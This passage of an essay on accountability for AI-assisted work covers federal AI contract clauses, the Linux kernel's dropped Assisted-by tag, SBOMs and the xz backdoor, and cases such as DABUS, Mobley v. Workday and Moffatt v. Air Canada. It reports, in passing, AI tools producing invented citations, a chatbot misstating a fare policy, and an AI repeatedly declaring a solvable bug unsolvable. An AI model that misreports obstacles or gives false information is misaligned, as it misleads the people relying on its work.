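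The US government's proposal mostly aims to protect government data. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft clause that would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild (2026). Industry objected, and GSA issued a revised version in June. The revised clause applies when a language model processes government data, and its duties extend to model developers and other companies that may have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). Australia's clauses put the duties on the supplier that deals with the agency.

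Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the clause would require contractors to document their systems, except for trade secrets. GSA would have to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract over it. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, the clause was not yet binding, since GSA was still collecting comments before formal rulemaking. The clause concentrates on data, so it would do little about invented footnotes.

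None of this does much to change who bears the loss when a consultant's AI makes a mistake. In Australia the consultant must still correct the work and is liable up to the cap, and the agency bears the rest. Approval could even help the consultant a little, because the Finance Department's standard terms reduce a consultant's liability to the extent that the agency's own actions contributed to the loss. The consultant might argue that the agency contributed by approving a faulty AI system. That argument looks weak if the approval required the consultant to check the output, so agencies have good reason to put that condition in writing.

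The law firm Mallesons warns that the model clause on approval is very broad and that agencies should think about how to apply it before copying it. Read literally, it might cover a consultant's spelling checker. But a narrower clause might not have covered Deloitte's mistake. Deloitte asked permission to use AI on the code, which it considered substantive work, but not on the citations, which it considered formatting.

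### Would naming the AI have prevented the errors?

Deloitte's later disclosure would have made no difference in the first version, because it concerned the wrong tool. With a more precise sentence, such as "we used ChatGPT to complete the citations", readers would have known where to look for errors. That might have saved some time, but Rudge and the journalist found the errors within seven weeks without it, and the report would already have been public.

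The same sentence would have been far more useful to the department on 1 July. Its official had already noticed three dead links in the footnotes and treated them as a formatting problem. To someone who knew that a model had completed the citations, a dead link would have suggested that the source might not exist. After the news broke, department staff checked the footnotes one by one and marked several sources "unable to find". They could have done this before publication, though they had only until 2 July to send comments.

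Still, Deloitte would have had to write the disclosure, and its staff didn't follow the firm's existing policy on telling clients about AI. People who think of a task as formatting are unlikely to mention it in a methodology section, whatever the policy.

A disclosure also covers only what its writer knows. Newfoundland's ten-year education plan, published a few months before the Deloitte story, contained AI-generated errors too. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who wrote the plan, said someone in the government probably introduced the errors after they submitted their draft, and the government later appeared to confirm this. If they had stated that they used no AI, that could have been true of their draft but false of the published plan.

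Keeping records would have helped more than a line disclosing the use of AI. After the errors came to light, Deloitte's chief risk officer had to direct a review of the whole report. The department says on its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* that it replaced the text again in February 2026 to make further corrections. Deloitte says its staff gave the AI a complete list of sources along with the draft citations. If they had kept that list and compared it with the output, they would have seen any book or article that appeared only in the output.

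## Software: sign-off, AI tags and component records

Software developers routinely keep better records than Deloitte's consultants did. Most projects use Git, a program that stores every change to the code with the date, the author's name and a short message. A named person must also vouch for each change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. In 2026 the kernel's developers spent months arguing about whether to record help from AI systems in the change history too.

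### How a change enters the kernel

A contributor to the Linux kernel emails each change, called a patch, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers, the developers in charge of the part of the code it affects. Related patches usually come with a cover letter, an email that introduces the set. Reviewers reply with objections, and the contributor sends new versions until a maintainer accepts one. At the start of each development cycle, maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to merge the patches they have collected into the official version.

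Once merged, the patch is a "commit", a permanent entry in the Git history. The commit message ends with a few standard lines. "Reviewed-by" names someone who has read the patch carefully, and "Fixes" points to the earlier commit that caused a bug. Each person who handled the patch before it was merged adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address. If Ana fixes a network driver and Ben maintains the network drivers, Ana signs off first and Ben adds his line below hers.

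The sign-off refers to a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The kernel adopted it in 2004, after the software company SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. People who sign off certify one of three things:

- they wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence;
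- someone who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

They also agree that the project may keep the record, including their name, indefinitely.

Unlike an engineer's seal, the certificate concerns the right to submit the code and doesn't promise that the code works, so someone who signs off a buggy patch hasn't certified anything false. Kernel developers enforce quality by expecting contributors to answer reviewers and fix what they break, and a maintainer can ignore patches from anyone who doesn't.

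Even the narrow promise is harder to give for AI-written code, because the programmer usually can't tell whether the model has reproduced someone else's code from its training data.

### A tag for AI help

Kernel developers began discussing a label for AI help in July 2025. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, Sasha Levin first tried marking an AI's work with "Co-developed-by", the kernel's existing line for a second author. David Hildenbrand replied that a new tag, such as "Assisted-by", would fit better. His suggestion made sense because the kernel's rules require each co-developer's sign-off to follow their name, so an AI listed there would have had to certify the origin of its code.

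The kernel's leading maintainers discussed the policy at their yearly summit that December, and Levin then recorded what they had agreed in a document on AI coding assistants. Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log. The document barred AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line. The person submitting the patch had to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complied with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility. The patch also had to carry an Assisted-by line with the agent's name and the model's version, for example "Claude:claude-3-opus".

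Few contributors saw the new rule. The kernel's main guide to submitting patches had no pointer to it until Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, proposed one. In March, Van Assche (2026) reported on the mailing list that checkpatch, the script developers run to find mistakes in their patches, flagged the tag the rule required.

In a message of 1 July, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a model over copyright, developers could find the commits that might contain infringing code. If a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, they could find the commits to check. Corbet couldn't guess whether either would prove useful. He counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

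### The argument over the tag

Christian Brauner, another maintainer, objected that the commit history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies. In July Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Theodore Ts'o supported dropping the model's name because some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). The project adopted the short form, so nobody could use the tag for either of the purposes Corbet remembered. If a court ruled against one company's model, developers would have thousands of commits marked "LLM" and no way to tell which had used that model.

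The tag could still help reviewers. Layton (2026) asked what anyone intended to do with it and proposed removing the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that he didn't care which model people named, or whether they made up a name. He wanted to know that a patch came from a language model so he could review it accordingly. If contributors lied about it, that would be "on them". In a related exchange that included Pinchart, two developers said they used the information to decide how to review a patch, and one also used it to decide how soon.

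Using the tag this way discourages people from adding it. In another message on the list, a reviewer writes that newcomers' patches that reek of AI get no attention. The reviewer reasonably wants to spend that time on people who might stay with the project. But an honest newcomer then gets less help than one who leaves the tag out, and someone points out earlier in the exchange that people will "obviously" stop disclosing.

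Some developers wanted a more informative label. Hildenbrand (2026) was more interested in how far people had used AI, and gave mock examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev (2026) found it easy to get an agent to write such notes, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer would learn much more from this than from the bare tag, because a patch with AI-written tests needs different checks from one with an AI-written design.

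The maintainers settled the matter on 8 October at their 2026 summit in Prague. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) draws on LWN's report of the meeting. In the Linux 7.3 cycle up to the seventh test release, 1,884 of 18,533 commits had the tag, about 10%. The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because contributors who use a model don't use it for every patch. But even if only 40% of patches were AI-assisted, about three in four of those had no tag, so a reviewer could conclude little from a missing one.

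Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might scare them off. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time on. The idea resembles De Bie's for mathematics papers. People with nothing to hide would be happy to use the tag, but people who did use AI could add it too.

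### What the kernel asks for now

The summit removed the tag but kept a weaker form of disclosure. According to LWN's report, excerpted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", and the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter. A message by Hildenbrand (2026) shows that Layton had suggested the same in July because a cover letter leaves room to explain how someone used the model.

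Reviewers see a cover letter when they need it, but Git doesn't store that email with the code. Someone who finds a flaw two years later will still see who signed off, but to learn whether an AI wrote the code, they will have to search the mailing list's archive and may find nothing. LPAR, a blog strongly opposed to the change, complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether serious defects came from AI-generated code. That objection is fair, though it applied almost as well to a tag that most contributors probably left out.

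LPAR's other objection concerns the GPL, the kernel's licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The licence depends on copyright, and the US Copyright Office doesn't register purely AI-generated material. LPAR warns that the licence will be unenforceable if nobody knows which parts a human wrote. The warning seems exaggerated, since people wrote nearly all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines before coding agents existed. But for new files, a record of what people wrote could be valuable evidence.

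The day after the summit, Levin proposed removing the tag from the documentation. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, and that Laurent Pinchart argued for keeping clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that the project wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using tools, and that by the same logic it could ban compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run. He expects contributors to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

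That reply answers a demand for a ban, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. The comparison with compilers doesn't help Torvalds much either, because every running Linux kernel can report which compiler and version built it. Linux records this because compilers occasionally have bugs and developers need to know which one to suspect.

Torvalds has called AI a tool just as clearly in other messages. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes one from July: "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use." Torvalds hasn't kept entirely to that view when giving credit. Willison also records that after a difficult debugging session in August, Torvalds complained that the AI had several times declared the problem unsolvable, then wrote "credit where credit is due" and let it write the commit message.

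In October he posted a set of ten patches that Anthropic's Claude Code had largely written under his direction. He ran the performance tests himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) says that reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and that he handed the work to another developer. People who write code by hand make such mistakes too, but the case shows that even Torvalds's understanding of a contribution doesn't replace a second reader.

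By early November the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentioned the tag. It still barred AI sign-offs and held submitters fully responsible for their contributions. A separate guide on tool-generated content also remained, and it asks contributors to be open about where their code came from. According to *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026), the kernel's guidance allows maintainers to demand extra tests for AI-assisted patches or reject them.

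Much of the November document is addressed to the AI itself. An assistant looking for bugs must try to reproduce each non-trivial one, write and test a fix, and state anything it couldn't build or test. It must leave the sign-off to a human and never send anything itself. The project calls AI a tool, but these instructions read more like those a manager would give a subcontractor.

### Agents that list themselves as co-authors

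Many programs outside the kernel already label AI work automatically. Since 2018, GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, has recognised a "Co-authored-by" line in commit messages and shown the people named there beside the main author. The line was meant for programmers who had worked on a change together. Claude Code adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" by default, and users can turn this off.

A commit line that lists Claude where a human author would appear works in practice as disclosure, with some advertising for the AI's maker. It looks like the stronger form of the contributor model, but hardly anyone treats it that way. A user who finds a bug won't write to the address given for Claude, and the human who made the commit answers for the change.

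Users of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, objected when it began adding Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as a co-author by default. Some complained that Copilot was credited on work they had done without it. A false credit is worse than a missing one in some respects, because an employer who restricts AI use might blame the programmer for it, and anyone counting the credits would overestimate how much Copilot had done.

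The kernel project relied on people to remember a tag, and most apparently didn't. An automatic line doesn't depend on anyone's memory or courage to disclose AI use. It would be more accurate if the software added it only when a model had changed the code, and recorded what the model did, as Ryabitsev's agent does. "Assisted-by" is also a better name than "Co-authored-by", since it doesn't suggest that the AI shares an author's duties.

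### Other projects' rules

| Project | Does it accept AI-assisted code? | What should the contributor disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, since October 2026 | Yes | How they made the patch, in the cover letter |
| Apache Software Foundation | Yes, if its licence rules allow the material | The tool, in a recommended "Generated-by" line |
| Fedora, 2025 policy | Yes | AI use, if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool |
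| QEMU, 2025 policy | No | Not applicable |
| Gentoo, 2024 policy | No | Not applicable |

Apache, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, is mainly concerned with whether the AI tool's terms and any copied material are compatible with its licence. The Fedora project, which makes a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, treats the contributor as the author and holds them accountable for everything they submit. It doesn't require them to mention AI help with grammar or spelling.

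QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, based its ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin. Its developers argued that contributors can't credibly certify their right to submit AI output as long as its copyright status is unsettled. The kernel uses the same certificate but lets the human sign for AI-assisted code, so the two projects disagree about how sure a signer must be. Gentoo, another version of Linux, also cited quality and ethical concerns.

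Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions. Posch gives no count, and Apache and Fedora are large exceptions. Bans are hard to enforce for the same reasons the kernel's tag failed. A contributor who ignores a disclosure rule can ignore a ban too, and good AI-written code doesn't look different from good human code. But a ban saves volunteers time by letting maintainers close obviously machine-made submissions without discussion.

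### Bills of materials and signed provenance

Tags in a commit message describe how people wrote the code, but companies that buy software often don't even know what is in it. A typical program includes hundreds of components that its developer didn't write, and many of those include others.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In 2021, the US government made SBOMs part of its plans for buying software and published their minimum contents, which include each component's supplier, name and version, how the components depend on each other, and who made the list and when. If someone finds a flaw in version 2.3 of a component, a hospital with SBOMs for its systems can search them for that component and version instead of phoning every supplier.

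An SBOM doesn't show whether a component is what it claims to be. For that, developers can use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards that began at Google. Its central idea is a provenance record for each finished file, stating which source code went into it and which system built it. SLSA has three levels for builds:

1. The provenance record exists.
2. A hosted build service, rather than a developer's own computer, builds the file and signs the record.
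3. The service is hardened so that the people who run a build can't forge its record.

A valid signature lets a buyer check that the file was built from the stated source code on the stated system. It doesn't show that the source code is good.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a free program for compressing files, and found that someone had hidden a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

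Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz almost alone for years when an account called Jia Tan began sending him useful patches in 2021. Other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Many investigators suspect that the people behind Jia Tan also ran those accounts. By 2023 Jia Tan was making releases.

Jia Tan put the malicious code into the public repository, disguised as damaged test files. The script that extracted it was only in the packaged release, which Jia Tan prepared and signed. When a Linux distributor built xz from that package under the right conditions, the script inserted the malicious code into liblzma, the part of xz that other programs use. On some systems the remote-login program loads liblzma through another component, so it loaded the backdoor too. The bad versions reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but Freund reported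 the backdoor before they spread to the editions that most servers run.

| What investigators needed to know | Record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems have the bad versions? | Full bill of materials | Every system that lists xz 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 |
| Did the release match the public code? | SLSA build provenance | That it didn't, if the project had required it |
| Which account added the hidden files? | Git history | Jia Tan |
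| Who is Jia Tan? | None | Nobody has publicly established this |

A bill of materials is useful only after someone has found the problem. Until Freund's discovery, an entry for xz 5.6.1 would have looked like evidence of a well-run system, because it was the newest version. A supplier that listed only the components the login program uses directly would have left out liblzma, the xz library.

Build provenance might have forced Jia Tan to change the plan. A hosted service that built the release from the public repository would have left out the script, which wasn't there. Jia Tan could then have added the script to the repository and got a valid provenance record for a backdoored release. That would have been riskier, because anyone could have read the script, but the disguised test files had been public for weeks and nobody had noticed.

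The Git history is the closest of these records to a credit line, and it correctly recorded which account made the changes. Two years of real work earned the name Jia Tan trust and reward, and the attackers used that trust. But the name couldn't be used to hold anyone accountable, because there was no known person behind it to question or punish. The kernel's sign-off would have the same problem, since its rules bar anonymous contributions but allow a known identity, and Jia Tan had spent years building one.

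An AI system's name on a commit is less misleading than Jia Tan's because nobody mistakes it for a person, but neither name identifies someone who can answer for the code. This is a good argument for the kernel's rule that a human must sign off. The rule is limited, though, because a signature is only as reliable as the project's knowledge of who is signing.

### Who answers for a free component

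Collin had given xz away, so nobody could reasonably have expected him to pay for the damage if the backdoor had worked. Open-source licences usually rule out such liability explicitly. The GPL, for example, provides software "as is", without warranty, and makes developers liable for damage only if the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing.

The kernel's rules make a submitter take "full responsibility" for AI-generated code, which makes the submitter accountable for the code but hardly affects legal liability. If such code crashes a hospital's servers, the person who signed off is expected to explain and fix the code on the mailing list. The hospital would probably have no claim against that person under the licence, and would turn to the company that sold it the servers.

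The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, makes manufacturers legally responsible for the security of hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Manufacturers must take due care that components from others, including free ones, don't make the product insecure. They must draw up a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least the top-level components, though they needn't publish it. If they find a weakness in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it and deal with it in their own product. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

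Volunteers who contribute to free software that they don't sell have no such duties. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, and regulators can't fine them under the Act. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027.

A company that sold internet routers containing xz 5.6.1 after that date would have to find the component, replace it and send its customers an update. It could not defend itself by blaming Jia Tan, who wrote the backdoor, or Collin, who owned the project. It might show regulators that it had chosen and checked its components with due care, since even experienced distributors had missed this backdoor. Compensation for injured customers is a matter for product-liability law.

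If the same company has an AI agent write part of the router's software, it has the same duties under the Act for the agent's code as for its employees' code, because it develops the product and sells it under its own name. Most of the Act's minimum list wouldn't help trace the agent's work, however, because code written for the product isn't an outside component.

### AI as a component

Software engineers have another way to name what went into a piece of work. A bill of materials lists a component such as the compression library xz so that someone can find it later, not to give credit or blame. Treating AI the same way is a version of the tool model with a compulsory record. The AI gets no credit, a person or company answers for the result, and the history shows which system did what.

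The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for machine-learning models, so the maker of a security camera can list the model that recognises faces. An AI agent that wrote the camera's software isn't inside the camera, just as a compiler isn't, so its name belongs in a provenance record next to the compiler's.

A record of which model wrote a piece of code would also be weaker evidence of a fault than a record of a component's version. Every copy of xz 5.6.1 contains the same malicious code, so finding that version in a list is close to finding the fault, whereas two functions written by the same model may have nothing in common. If researchers discovered that one model often left out checks on the length of incoming data, a company with good records could find the 4,000 functions that model had written and test those first. It would still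 have to test each of them, and most would probably be fine.

This only works if the record names the model and version. "LLM" is too vague, as the kernel's short tag was, and even a product name may be if the company updates the model without changing the name. A code that the developer can match to a model later would easily answer Ts'o's objection about unreleased models. Brauner's objection about advertising is harder to answer in a public history, but a company can keep the names in a separate file that outsiders don't see unless something goes wrong.

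The hardest part is keeping the entry neutral. The kernel's "Fixes" line is fairly neutral. It identifies the commit that caused a bug, and so in effect the person who wrote it, but developers use it mostly to work out which older versions need the repair. "Assisted-by" never became as neutral, because reviewers used it to decide whose patches deserved their time. They had good reason to, since large numbers of careless AI patches take up many hours of maintainers' time. But a label that affects how people treat the contributor is no longer just a component entry, and contributors will have an incentive to leave it out.

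One remedy is to separate the two uses. The agent could automatically write its name and version into the stored record, for whoever has to trace a fault later. The contributor would tell the reviewer what they had and hadn't checked, which is more useful for deciding how closely to read a patch. Under the October decision, the kernel project asks contributors for something like this disclosure, but keeps no systematic record of agents' names and versions.

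## Courts and statutes: inventor, agent or product

The Linux kernel's rules on AI apply only to people who want their patches merged, but courts and legislatures set rules for everyone on who owns what an AI system produces and who pays for the harm it does. Litigants have already brought versions of all three models to court. An inventor wanted patent offices to name his AI system on his patents, a rejected job applicant sued a software company, arguing that it had acted as the employers' agent, and an airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told a passenger.

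### DABUS and the word "inventor"

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS. From 2018 he applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency beacon, naming DABUS as the inventor of both and claiming the patents for himself. This was the stronger form of the contributor model, except that the machine's owner would have kept all the rights.

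US inventors have to sign an oath, which DABUS could not do, so Thaler made a statement on its behalf. He also filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Congress had defined an inventor as an "individual", and the judges took this to mean a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2023.

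The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result that December. Lord Kitchin held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin replied that this rule covers only physical things. He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

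Thaler lost partly because he candidly named his AI system as the inventor. Without a patent, he can't stop anyone from making the container. Someone less scrupulous with the same machine could have named himself as the inventor and probably got the patents.

Other countries gave different answers. In 2021 an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, accepted DABUS as an inventor. He pointed out that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a machine. A larger bench reversed his decision the next year. South Africa's patent office, which doesn't assess whether an invention deserves a patent, granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor.

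Journal editors excluded AI authors mainly because software can't take responsibility for a paper. The judges in Thaler's cases didn't need that argument because they were interpreting statutes that legislators had written with people in mind.

### When a person prompts and a model invents

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since issued its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which took effect on 28 November 2025 and replaced guidance from February 2024. The office calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. Examiners must reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If a foreign application names an AI system as the sole inventor, an applicant can't use its earlier filing date for a US application.

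The test for a human inventor is "conception", which means having a definite and complete idea of the working invention in mind. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. When several people worked on an invention, examiners also apply the *Pannu* factors from a 1998 case, which include whether each person contributed significantly. The 2024 guidance adapted these factors to a person working with an AI system. The new guidance limits them to human collaborators, on the grounds that a machine can't be a joint inventor and so the question of joint inventorship doesn't arise.

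The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) think this is a change of emphasis rather than of law, because both versions rely on the same court decisions. They think the office's new director wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

On a strict reading, though, the guidance leaves some inventions without an inventor. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model returns one that works. If a colleague had supplied the molecule, the colleague would be the inventor. The USPTO allows inventors to use the ideas of others, but it still expects the human to have conceived the invention, and this chemist had only a goal until the model supplied the complete idea of the molecule. Similarly, nobody qualifies as the author of a paper that an AI agent wrote almost alone.

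In practice the chemist will probably get the patent, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. But if the chemist later sues a competitor for copying the molecule, the competitor can argue that the patent names the wrong inventor and demand the chemist's chatbot logs, which journals and clients seldom see. If the court agreed, it could find the patent invalid, and the chemist would lose the exclusive rights after years of relying on them.

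### A picture with no author

Thaler made a similar attempt in copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a system he called the Creativity Machine as its sole author and himself only as the owner. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused to register it because no human had made it.

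The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes, so the judges looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to heirs, and an owner transfers it by signing a document. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine.

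Thaler also argued that the picture was a "work made for hire". Under that rule, the law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create, so a film studio can be the author of a film. If the Creativity Machine counted as his employee, he would be the author. The court answered that a human must have created the work, even when the law treats someone else as its author.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal doesn't decide the question, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case. For now Thaler again bears the loss, because US copyright doesn't stop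 anyone from copying the picture.

The UK Parliament dealt with ownership differently in 1988, by giving the title of author to someone who hadn't created the work. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the UK copyright act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating it as the author. Thaler might have qualified under that rule, but his machine would not have.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employers' agent

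Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that every one rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software. US laws against job discrimination apply to employers, but Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those words to rule that a company can itself be liable for discrimination if it takes on an employer's traditional job of deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. Employers had allegedly handed Workday that job.

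The agent in this ruling is the company Workday, which allegedly used its software to do the employers' work. The distinction between company and software is easy to lose, partly because Judge Lin wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent versus a live human one". *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay on the case, ends with the claim that the algorithm was always the agent, although its legal argument concerns the vendor. California's employment regulations of October 2025 are clearer, defining an agent as "any person" who does an employer's traditional job on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. Under that definition, the agent is the person or company that uses the system.

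In Judge Lin's example of why the vendor's own liability matters, a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the vendor weren't an agent, nobody would be liable for it. Employers could then escape liability by handing decisions to someone else, "or here, artificial intelligence".

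She also explained which vendors are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in that decision. Neither does the company whose email program sends the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others, which would mean Workday took part in the decision.

Control is the difficult part of this theory because an agent generally acts under the principal's control, yet one of Judge Lin's reasons for allowing claims against Workday was that its customers allegedly did not control its tools closely. Chang answers that an unused right to control is enough, and that employers have this right because they can switch features off, override a recommendation or cancel the contract. That seems correct as law, but it doesn't distinguish Workday from the spreadsheet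 maker, whose customers can also change the settings or stop using the product. The spreadsheet test works because it depends on who decides, which may vary between employers. Chang accepts this for tools that only make recommendations. If recruiters rarely depart from the recommendations, the vendor has in effect made the decision.

The July 2024 ruling decided only that the case could go ahead, and Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She allowed his claims of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his claim that Workday was an employment agency.

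In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants over forty, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss new claims under California law and the federal disability law. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one of these claims concerns "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history.

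Workday asked the judge on 10 November to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the group. It also says that each employer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday was an agent. Finally, it says that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. If that comparison holds up, it would seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case, because it would suggest that the features made no difference. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

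Until then the applicants bear the loss. If they win, Workday would have to pay them, but its contracts could shift some of the cost to the employers that are its customers. According to Chang, Workday negotiates clauses with them on which party covers such claims.

This is a stricter version of the subcontractor model than the one lawyers and auditors use. When a court sanctions a lawyer over an invented citation, it does not penalize the chatbot's maker. If Mobley's theory succeeds, an outsider can claim directly from the company that supplied the AI, and the employer remains liable as well. Chang argues, however, that an employer that downloads a freely available model and runs it itself has delegated nothing to the model's publisher, so only the employer would be liable.

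### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the chatbot as part of the website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that a passenger could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

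In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

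Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had counted as a person, because an airline is generally responsible for what its employees tell passengers in the course of their work. The argument required the chatbot to be independent of the company, but Air Canada had put it on its own website to speak to customers on the airline's behalf.

Rivers found that Air Canada had been negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This is narrower than making the airline liable for every wrong answer. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada might have had a better defence if it had shown how it tested the chatbot, but it gave the tribunal no information about the system. It had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in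 fares.

The case has become a standard citation on AI liability, although it was a small claim about a conversation that took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other courts don't have to follow it, but they may well find its reasoning easy to accept, because it applies the ordinary rule that a company is responsible for errors made with its tools, such as a misprinted timetable that misleads a customer.

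### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California lawmakers barred a defense like Air Canada's before seeing whether it would succeed in the state's courts. Under AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, as Public.Law reproduces it. The State Assembly approved the bill's final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

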